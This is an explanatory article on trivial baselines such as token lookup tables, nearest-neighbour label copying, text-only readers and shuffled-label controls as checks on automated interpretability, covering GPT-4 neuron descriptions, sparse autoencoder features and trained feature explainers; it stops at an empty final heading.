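# Trivial baselines as a check on claimed progress in automated interpretability

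## What automated explainers do and what a trivial baseline tests

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in words, what parts of a neural network do or represent. A neural network learns its behaviour from data and stores it as a very large collection of numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers stand for. Researchers first worked this out by hand, one component at a time, which is impractical for networks with billions of components. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to automate this work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to OpenAI's announcement under the same title, GPT-4 wrote and scored a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. The researchers hoped to find problems, such as deception, that a model's outputs alone might not reveal.

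Explanations written by a language model tend to sound right whether or not they are, so researchers score them. A score means little without a comparison. A *trivial baseline* is a method that researchers run on the same test for comparison, and it uses little or no learning, or less information than the method under study. If copying an old answer scores nearly as well as a trained explainer, the training added little on that test.

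### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the *activation*, and a neuron is one position in such a vector. The *target model* is the network that researchers want to explain, and the *explainer* is the model or procedure that produces the description.

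Single neurons are hard to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible cause is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as its own direction in the space of activations. A *feature* is a direction that researchers take to represent a concept or pattern.

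As an invented example, take a model with only two neurons, where the direction (1, 0) stands for city names, (0, 1) for questions and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. At the word "Paris" in a recipe for onion soup, the activation is (5, 4), which is 2 times the city direction plus 5 times the recipe direction. The city contributes 2 to the first neuron's value of 5 and the recipe contributes 3, but nobody could work out that split from the 5 alone.

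A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns such directions and does the splitting. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here each d is a feature's direction, each f(x) is how active that feature is on this token, and b is a constant offset. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing x accurately and penalises the sum of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero. In the example, (5, 4) could also be 5 times "city names" plus 4 times "questions", a total of 9. The city-and-recipe version totals 7, so its penalty is smaller. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

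The SAE's directions have no names. A *feature label* is a short text that describes which inputs make a feature active. For example, a suitable label for a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" is "city names" (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*).

### Kinds of explainer

The classical way to label a feature is to show a language model examples of text where the feature is active. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran their target models over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. They then cut out 32-token passages, marked the active tokens, and asked a language model for the common pattern. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) is typical. It contains the ten passages where the feature is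 strongest and a request for a description of one or two sentences. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples give concise labels that miss the weaker cases, while examples from the whole range can give labels too broad to be useful. In this set-up the explainer receives only text with marks and numbers on it, not activation vectors.

A *trained labeller* labels a feature from its direction instead of from example passages. Li, Guo and colleagues insert the direction into a language model's input as if it were a word, and train the model to output the label that an example-based pipeline had already produced for that feature. The trained model can then label directions for which nobody has collected examples.

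*Activation verbalizers* are more ambitious. They take an activation as input and describe it, or answer questions about it, in words. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert a single activation into a prompt and need no further training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Latent interpretation tuning trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened that training in *Activation Oracles*. In one demonstration, their oracle names a secret word, "tree", from the activations of a model trained to hint at the word without ever using it.

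Finally, researchers can ask the target model about itself, for example whether its answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. Li, Guo and colleagues train models on questions like this one and get the true answers from experiments that remove the hint. This approach is appealing because a model might have access to its own workings that no outside observer has.

### Scoring an explanation

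The true meanings of features are unknown, so every score is a proxy. Bills and colleagues introduced the *simulator score*. A language model, the simulator, receives a label and a text and predicts how active the feature should be on each token. Given the label "city names", a good simulator predicts a high number at "Paris" and a low one at "soup". The score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's true activations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exactly the same pattern, even if every prediction is exactly half the true value, and 0 when they are unrelated.

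Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. In *detection*, a language model gets a label and several passages and picks the passages that activate the feature. In one of Paulo and colleagues' examples, the label is about the tight end position in American football, so the model should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski but not one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. A variant called *fuzzing* marks some tokens in each passage, and the model decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Researchers often report both as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on positive and negative examples, so guessing scores 50%.

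In *generation* scoring, a language model writes new texts from the label, and the researchers count how many of them activate the feature. This catches overly broad labels that other scores can miss. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it passes a test against random passages because few of them contain the word. Generation exposes the error if the model writes about a bus stop, since the feature stays inactive. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, but it could still get a perfect generation score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives another example of an overly broad label. For a neuron that responds to pets, a metric that counts only how many of the active cases a label covers gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet".

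When a stored label exists, a *language-model judge* can compare the new label with it. The judge used by Li, Guo and colleagues gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and it agreed with human raters 81.25% of the time. Verbalizers that answer questions are usually graded by checking whether the output contains the right answer. Free descriptions of an activation have no reference answer to check against. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an alternative in which a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

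Most of these scores concern when a feature is active, not whether it causes anything in the target model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tests causation separately by intervening on the neuron. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature by both its activity and its causal effect, so a high simulator score supports only the first part of the definition.

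### Nearest neighbours and lookup tables

Some baselines use the same information as the explainer and far less machinery. A *nearest-neighbour baseline* takes a new feature, finds the most similar feature in the training data, and returns its label unchanged. Li, Guo and colleagues measure similarity by the inner product of the two directions (multiply matching entries, then add):

label for v = label of the training feature vᵢ with the largest vᵢ · v

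With the three features from the onion soup example, a new direction (0.98, 0.2) has inner products of 0.98 with "city names", 0.2 with "questions" and about 0.75 with "recipes", so the baseline returns "city names". A *lookup table* is a cruder baseline that stores, for example, a feature's average activation on each token and ignores the rest of the sentence. Bills and colleagues list token lookup baselines in their contribution notes, so this check dates from the method's introduction.

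These baselines test whether a learned explainer is needed. If a baseline matches the explainer, the explainer is not needed for that test, perhaps because the test features lie very close to the training features. A match does not show that the labels are false or the directions meaningless, since the nearest-neighbour rule uses the same directions and labels. If the nearest-neighbour rule does worse than the explainer, then the explainer does more than copy its closest training example, though averaging over several neighbours might still match it.

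### Readers of the input text

A *text-only baseline* is a language model that answers the same question from the input text, without the target model's activations. It tests whether answering the benchmark's questions requires access to the target model's internals.

The logic of trivial baselines comes from research on language benchmarks. In natural language inference, a system gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or neither. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained one classifier on both sentences and another on only the hypothesis. The first was right 88.28% of the time. The second should have had to guess among the three answers, but it was right 70.10% of the time because the people who wrote the hypotheses left telltale patterns in their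 wording.

Suppose a verbalizer receives activations from a text about the United States and has to name the country's currency. It answers "dollar", as would anyone who had seen the text. There are at least three ways it could have reached that answer, and the benchmark scores them all the same. The verbalizer may have picked up the target model's own knowledge of the currency. It may have performed *text inversion*, which means recovering the words "United States" from the activations and supplying "dollar" from its own memory. Or it may have guessed from the question.

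A text-only win therefore shows that the benchmark cannot prove that the verbalizer used the activations, although the verbalizer may still use them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for benchmarks in general, between the existence of a shortcut and a model's reliance on it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) treats reliance as a separate question, to be settled by changing part of the input. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, apply a version of this test to activations by feeding the verbalizer activations from identical tokens that appeared in different surrounding texts. If the answers differ meaningfully, the verbalizer is using more than the tokens.

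The failure of a text-only baseline also needs careful interpretation, because it rules out only one shortcut. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together gave away the answer, though neither did so alone. Every baseline that saw only one of the two sentences scored at chance, but a model that saw both could still cheat easily by using the code words.

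The comparison can also be unfair to the verbalizer, which may get the activation of only a single token while the text-only model gets the whole passage. Bauer and colleagues recommend giving the verbalizer activations from at least 20 tokens. They add that verbalizers would still have some use even if the two tied on every task, because it can matter whether one particular activation contains a piece of information. But a tie would undermine the case for using verbalizers as monitors, since a monitor could be given the text instead.

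### Null controls

A *null control* breaks the link between explanation and target to test whether the score measures what it should. The simplest version shuffles the labels among the features. If the recipe feature scores as well with "city names" as with "recipes", the score does not depend on the label. Other versions replace the learned features with random directions, or the target model with an untrained network.

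The practice has a precedent in Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from activations. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random answer and trained the probe again. The gap in accuracy between the real task and the random one, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success comes from the activations rather than from its own capacity to learn.

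It is hard to fully break the link between activations and labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. Each distinct word had one fixed random tag, and activations carry a good deal of information about which word they belong to. The method could therefore probably learn the tags from the activations, so the control did not measure guessing alone.

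When a null control scores close to the real explanations, a high score is not evidence about them. The explanations may still be true, and a ranking based on the scores may still hold. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a rule that only counts the marked tokens can outscore language-model scorers on a public set of fuzzing tests, but found no proof that published rankings were wrong. Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the score of the best rule that ignores explanations, and a shuffled explanation's score does not.

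### Another model in place of the target

*Privileged access* is access to information about a model that can be obtained from its internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. Li, Guo and colleagues make this idea testable by hypothesizing that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. The baseline is another model trained on the same explanations, and researchers compare how accurately the two models explain the first one's computations.

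If the other model does as well as the target, being the target gave no advantage on that task. When both models receive the target's activations, a tie is not evidence against the activations as a source of information, since both models may be using them. When the question is about behaviour and the other model has only examples of it, a tie suggests that an outsider can predict the behaviour well enough from those examples.

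When a target model explains its own activations better than an outside model does, the reason may be privileged access or a poor translation between the two models. Different models encode information in different vector spaces, so an outside explainer may need a learned translation before it can use the target's activations. Li, Guo and colleagues found that a better-prepared translation closed much of the gap for a larger outside model.

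### The baseline share

Scores from different studies come on different scales, and the *baseline share* puts them on a common one. It is the part of a method's score above the floor that the baseline also reaches:

baseline share = (baseline − floor) / (method − floor)

The *floor* is the score from guessing or a null control. The baseline share is the baseline's gain over the floor divided by the method's gain over the floor. If guessing scores 20 points, a trivial baseline 50 and the method 60, the share is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 30/40 = 0.75. A share of 0 means that the baseline does no better than the floor, 1 means that it ties with the method, and anything higher means that it beats the method. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a related measure for probes, the fraction of the control task's error that a probe removes. Unlike the baseline share, which compares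 the baseline with the method, that fraction compares the method with a perfect score.

A share of 0.75 does not mean that the method reached three quarters of its correct answers the same way the baseline did. If the points are correct answers out of 100, the method and the baseline could both be right on 50 items or on as few as 10, and only an item-by-item comparison would show how many.

The number is misleading when nobody knows the floor. In the example, the same two scores would give a share of 0.83 with a floor of 0 and 0.5 with a floor of 40. This is a particular worry with language-model judges, which may give partial credit to vague labels. That would raise the floor above zero by an unknown amount until someone measures it with shuffled labels.

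The share also misleads when the method scores close to the floor. If the floor is 20, the method scores 22 and the baseline scores 21, the share is 0.5, but two more points for the baseline would make it 1.5. The choice of metric can make a method score near the floor. Bauer and colleagues describe a yes-or-no task on which a verbalizer's accuracy was exactly at chance because it kept answering "No", although its internal preference between "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well.

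Noisy labels distort the comparison more subtly. The stored labels come from an automated pipeline, and in Li, Guo and colleagues' tests they earned a simulator score of only 43.3 out of 100, so an explainer that scores 45 is far from perfect but already above the labels it learned from. Purely random label errors would pull the method and the baseline towards the floor in proportion, leaving the baseline's share unchanged. Systematic errors would make that share too high, because a nearest-neighbour baseline copies labels from the same pipeline, including their mistakes and habits of phrasing, and a judge that compares its output with other labels from that pipeline will reward it for them. An explainer that gave the true meaning would lose points.

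## GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, against a table of average activations per token

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced automated descriptions of neurons and also tested a token lookup table, which predicts a neuron's average activation for each token regardless of the surrounding text. If the table predicts a neuron's activations about as well as GPT-4's description does, the description may have captured little more than a list of words.

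### From activations to a score

GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with a number next to each. GPT-4 replied with a short description, and in a separate call it simulated the neuron on new excerpts.

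The simulator score pools the tokens of all excerpts into one correlation between true activations a and predicted activations p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² )

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so random excerpts often contain no activity to predict. According to Atkinson and Feucht's seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the team testing GPT-4's descriptions therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix a neuron's strongest excerpts with random ones.

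The scores were low, averaging 0.15 for GPT-4's descriptions and 0.18 for those written by people, according to the lecture slides *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"). Since people hardly did better, much of the difficulty probably comes from the neurons themselves, many of which respond to several unrelated things.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the target model's output changes:

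ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its mean)

This formula includes a trivial baseline, since a simulation scores 0 if it disturbs the output as much as a constant value does. But the test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

### How the table works

Take an invented neuron that is active on "all", but only after "not". Suppose that the text used to fill the table contains "all" four times, twice after "not" with an activation of 8 and twice elsewhere with an activation of 0. The table stores the mean, (8 + 8 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 4, and it stores 0 for every other token. Now run it on a new text of eight tokens:

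| Token | not | all | birds | fly | but | all | birds | hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Table's prediction | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 1. The products of their deviations from that average sum to 24, the squared deviations of the true activations sum to 56, and those of the predictions sum to 24. The score is 24 / √(56 × 24), or about 0.65.

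Predicting 4 instead of 8 at the first "all" does not lower the score, because correlation ignores scale. The table scores below 1 only because it predicts the same value at the second "all", where "not" is missing. The description "the word 'all'" would also score 0.65, while "the word 'all' after 'not'" could score 1. If the text had ended after "fly", the table and both descriptions could all have scored 1. A test therefore needs text in which the right word appears in the wrong context, which a neuron's strongest excerpts seldom contain.

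GPT-4 made this mistake on a real neuron in an example from the lecture slides. When it was given only excerpts that strongly activated the neuron, its explanation was "all". It changed this to "not all" after it was given a sentence in which "all" didn't activate the neuron. OpenAI reports that this kind of revision, in which GPT-4 generates possible counterexamples and is then shown the neuron's responses, raised scores.

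The table also helped researchers find interesting neurons. According to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues, Dan Mossing discovered many non-trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes, by comparing neurons with token baselines. No single word marks a simile, so a table will predict such a neuron badly.

### The comparison by layer

Atkinson and Feucht reproduce a plot that compares, layer by layer, GPT-4's usual descriptions, the lookup table, and descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. They report that scores are generally low and fall with depth. They give no figures for the table and do not state which method scored higher, so we cannot calculate a baseline share from their notes.

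In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) published figures for a similar table on a different model, with six layers of 3,072 neurons. Their explainer is an algorithm rather than a language model. It builds a graph of the tokens that activate a neuron and the earlier tokens required as context, for example "except" after "everyone". For each neuron, they used ten of the excerpts that activate it most strongly to build the graph and the table, and ten others for testing. Their table stores the maximum activation on each token instead of the mean.

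A neuron counted as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Precision is the fraction of predicted firings that happened, recall is the fraction of actual firings that the method predicted, and F1 combines the two into one number that is low if either is low.

| Layer | Graph, F1 | Token table, F1 | Token table, precision | Token table, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
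| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

With a floor of 0, the baseline share is 0.78 in the first layer and between 0.67 and 0.74 in the others. In the last layer, the table still finds about four fifths of the firings, but four out of five of its predictions are false alarms. Storing the five preceding tokens as well does not solve this "not all" problem. That version had a precision of 0.97 in the first layer but a recall of only 0.13, because exact sequences rarely recur.

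The graph beats the table in every layer, so modelling context helps. Like GPT-4's descriptions, the graph gets worse in later layers. Foote and colleagues observe that early neurons tend to respond to a few specific tokens in narrow contexts, and later ones to more abstract concepts. In GPT-2 XL, Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 neurons with the highest simulator scores are mostly in the early layers, and OpenAI calls most of its well-explained neurons "not very interesting". GPT-4's best scores probably came largely from neurons that a table would also predict well, although this is inferred from three separate findings rather than measured.

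A baseline that ignores tokens altogether scored higher than GPT-4's simulations on OpenAI's own data. The scoring files list each neuron's five strongest excerpts first. In Chen's test on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that uses only this order scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. With a floor of 0, the rule's baseline share is 1.42. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, which inflates its score, and there is no sign that GPT-4 exploited the order. But the result shows that, on these neurons, knowing which excerpts were the active ones earned a higher score than GPT-4's predictions about individual tokens.

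### The best descriptions under a harder test

Even with an average score of 0.15, the few high-scoring descriptions could still be accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined a random sample of 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 (0.6% of the total) whose descriptions scored at least 0.8.

For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on them in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. Precision was 0.64, so neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the strings that fit their descriptions. Recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the strings that activated the neurons. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was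 active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The descriptions did far better than random pairings of descriptions and neurons, with an average F1 of 0.56 against 0. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak, whereas a correlation depends mostly on the strong ones. Some of the missing recall may come from weak activations that don't belong in a short description.

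But the researchers show how a wrong description can get a perfect simulator score. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but be described as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the error shows only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts in the scoring set. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of catching the error is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) makes the same criticism, that the score depends disproportionately on recall and so fails to penalize overly broad descriptions. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a slightly negative correlation (−0.1) with the simulator score. The simulator scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a range narrow enough to hide most relationships, but a user could not have used them to pick out the accurate descriptions.

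Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. To test a neuron, they take its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" and insert it into the run on 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, replacing whole groups of neurons at once. They chose the groups by GPT-4's descriptions and scores, at random, or by a simple rule that picks neurons with high activations on the relevant tokens and low activations on the rest.

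The simple rule did far better than GPT-4's descriptions or random selection. Groups chosen by the descriptions did about as well as random groups, except for numbers, where they beat random groups but were still far behind the rule. In the first layer, the rule's top 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

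The rule had an unfair advantage because it used activations on the test inputs. OpenAI had also said from the start that its descriptions cover only what activates a neuron, not the neuron's downstream effects. Even so, a list of activations per token would have been more useful than the descriptions for editing how the model handles verbs.

### Whether SAE features are different

Perhaps neurons are the wrong thing to describe. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain better. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 these directions scored an average of 0.718 on top-and-random text, against 0.147 for the neurons. Sparse autoencoders are also meant to find better directions, but their training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and devoting features to common tokens is an easy way to achieve that.

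Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that many SAE features memorise short token sequences. These sequences are far more common in the training text than any particular long passage, so memorising them reduces the reconstruction error quickly. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

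To fix this, they put a lookup table inside the SAE. The table stores a vector for each token and adds it to the SAE's usual sum of features, so the features only have to account for what the token alone does not explain. The new SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features were active on any single token shown without context. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for one type of SAE. The researchers acknowledge that 20 features is a small sample.

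Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, find a much smaller number for the same family of SAEs. They count a feature only if one whole word accounts for at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations and the highest activation is well above the next. In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualify, 91% of them in the first layer. They report this as 1.48% of features, but they divided the count from all twelve layers by the number of features in a single layer. The 364 features are 0.12% of the 294,912 in all twelve layers.

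Most of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Cho and colleagues' count rises from 364 to 4,227 if it includes fragments of words. A lookup table can handle fragments as easily as words, as well as a feature that responds to fifty different tokens, as long as context does not matter. The strict count therefore understates what a table could predict. Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate may overstate it, since a feature that responds to a token on its own may behave differently in a sentence. Scoring a table against feature labels would settle the question, but neither team did this.

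Newer models seem to have the same problem. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 features from a standard SAE on Qwen3.5-9B, and only 17.2% passed a blinded test for high-level meaning. To pass, at least six of ten contexts where a feature activated strongly had to share a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The rest are not all token detectors, since features with no clear pattern also fail. The paper also tested reasoning passages in which a model changes its plan. With cue words such as "wait" removed, features from two standard kinds of SAE detected under 5% of the changes, while features from an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text detected 66%.

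A feature that a table can predict has a trivial description, but it may still affect the model's output. Cho and colleagues found that deleting single-token features significantly lowered the model's score for the token in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer they tested.

### Is a table an explanation?

One argument for GPT-4's descriptions is that nobody can read a lookup table. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so full tables for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would hold about 15 billion numbers, ten times the model's parameter count. A person can read a sentence, disagree with it and apply it to words missing from the table. On this view, a short description may be more useful than the table even if it scores lower.

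This is right as far as it goes, and even Huang and colleagues accept that the descriptions can help researchers to explore hypotheses.

A description is only worth reading if it is roughly true, and many of GPT-4's descriptions are also less clear than they look. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A table of average activations has thousands of entries, but its predictions are definite.

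For many neurons, the table can also be cut to its ten largest entries, which fit on one line, because nearly all the others are close to zero. Language models can turn such lists into sentences, as GPT-4 did with the table's top entries in OpenAI's comparison. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model only the tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses in the target model's output. Descriptions based on text that activates a feature were usually better at predicting what activates it, but the gap was sometimes small.

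A list of ten tokens is therefore a fairer baseline for a ten-word description. The description should do better on the "not all" neuron, because no list of single tokens can express the condition. If a neuron responds only to "Wednesday", GPT-4's description adds nothing to a list containing that one token.

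## Explainers trained on feature labels, against copying the nearest labelled feature

A trained explainer labels a feature from its direction, without the example texts that GPT-4 used to describe neurons. It is trained on features that already have labels, so the obvious trivial baseline is to copy the label of the most similar training feature. In the main experiment of this kind, by Li, Guo and colleagues, copying scored about three quarters as high as the trained explainer on new features.

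### How the explainer learns

The target model was Llama-3.1-8B. Its features came from Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for every layer of the model, and their labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features with automatically written labels. Neuronpedia had no features for one of the 32 layers, so Li and colleagues held out 50 test features from each of the other 31, for a total of 1,550.

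The explainer started as a copy of the same Llama model. It received a question about which inputs activate a feature, with the feature's direction v in place of a word, and training made the stored label more probable as the answer:

loss = −average of log p(label | v, layer)

Suppose the stored label is "city names", and the explainer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.4. The whole label has a probability of 0.2, so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If both probabilities rise to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.2. "Names of towns" would be nearly as good a description, but making it more probable does not reduce the loss, so the explainer learns the phrasing of the labels along with their meaning.

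The copying baseline uses the same training features and labels but no learning. It returns the label of the training feature whose inner product with v is largest.

Li and colleagues also tested an untrained baseline, *SelfIE*, by inserting v into an unchanged Llama and having it complete a sentence about the meaning of the word "v". The answer depends heavily on the length of the inserted vector, so they tried five lengths, from v to 50v, and reported the best of the five explanations. That makes the score an upper limit for the method, since a user would first have to find the right length.

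### The scores

Li and colleagues used a language-model judge and a simulator to score the outputs for held-out features. They ran two further tests on vectors unlike those in training, one with full activations from web text and the other with the difference between two activations, such as those for "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

| Method | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Full activations, simulator | Activation differences, simulator |
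|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, all layers | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
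| SelfIE, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Stored labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Scores are out of 100, with standard errors of 1 or less. The same-layer search considers only features from the layer that v came from. The February 2026 version of the paper moved this search from the main results to an appendix.

The trained Llama explainer beats every baseline on every test, so it does more than copy the label of the nearest training feature. With a floor of 0, the baseline share for copying the nearest label from any layer is 0.77 by the judge, 0.75 by the simulator, 0.78 on full activations and 0.58 on activation differences. Using the best baseline for each test, the shares are 0.77, 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89. The share rises most on activation differences, where limiting the search for the nearest feature to one layer cuts the explainer's lead from 13.5 points to 3.4.

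The results include no shuffled labels, so the true floor is unknown. The judge gives partial credit, and one example in its instructions assigns "mentions of dogs and cats" the second-lowest of five ratings, which converts to 0.25, when the stored label is "references to farm animals". If shuffled labels scored 20 on average, the share based on the judge's scores would fall from 0.77 to 0.69. The judge's 81.25% agreement with people also includes partial credit for near-agreement. On 100 pairs of outputs, the judge and a human annotator gave the same verdict 64 times and opposite verdicts 3 times.

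Copying can only reuse the stored labels, which score 43.3 with the simulator. Its score of 33.7 is therefore 78% of what it would get if it always found a perfect match.

Li and colleagues looked at 100 outputs that the judge had scored 0. They attributed about 44% to poor stored labels, 27% to explainer errors, and the rest to judge errors and features that are almost never active. In one case of a poor label, the feature is active on phrases such as "rather than". Its stored label describes computational terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. This is good evidence that the explainer can improve on its training labels, but it doesn't show how much the same bad labels lower the copying baseline's score. Correcting both scores would require the same analysis of the baseline's outputs.

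The simulator may also favour the explainer. Li and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia labels using a method from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which a small language model is fine-tuned to predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token. Choi and colleagues warn that such a simulator can learn patterns that mean nothing to people and then reward descriptions that people find less clear. In their test on 100 neurons, machine-written descriptions averaged 0.61 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.38 with a larger model that was only prompted. A human expert's descriptions averaged 0.55 and 0.34. The machine-written descriptions scored higher with both simulators, but both sets of scores were much lower with the prompted one, so the scores in the table are not comparable with the 0.15 for GPT-4's neuron descriptions.

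### Full activations and explainers built from other models

An activation usually mixes several features, so copying a single label is a poor strategy. For example, the invented activation (5, 4) from the onion soup recipe is 2 times the city direction plus 5 times the recipe direction. Its inner products are 5 with "city names", 4 with "questions" and 6.2 with "recipes", so copying returns "recipes" and leaves out Paris. An explainer that writes its own text could include both.

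Copying beat two of the outside models on full activations, although both had beaten it on the held-out features. Qwen3-8B scored 21.1 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 or 33.8, compared with 38.9 for copying and 43.3 for untrained SelfIE.

The likely reason is that these models receive poorly translated vectors from the target. Explainer training fits the translating matrix, called the projection, only on SAE directions. The 70B model's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when Li and colleagues first fitted its projection to real activations. Copying and SelfIE need no projection because they stay in the target's own vector space.

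The copying result weakens one argument for privileged access. Li and colleagues take Llama's lead over Qwen as evidence for privileged access, on this task and on two others about interventions and removed inputs. On full activations, the lead is 29 points. But copying uses no knowledge of any model's workings and still beats Qwen by 18 points, so most of the lead can be explained without self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B, a separate model whose activations closely resemble the target's, scored 49.3, level with the target.

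A smaller replication on Gemma-2-9B gave broadly similar results. The judge scored the target's own explainer at 43.5 and its instruction-tuned variant at 57.1. A trained Llama explainer scored 34.5, compared with 33.1 for same-layer copying, a difference close to the margin of error.

### What happens with fewer labels

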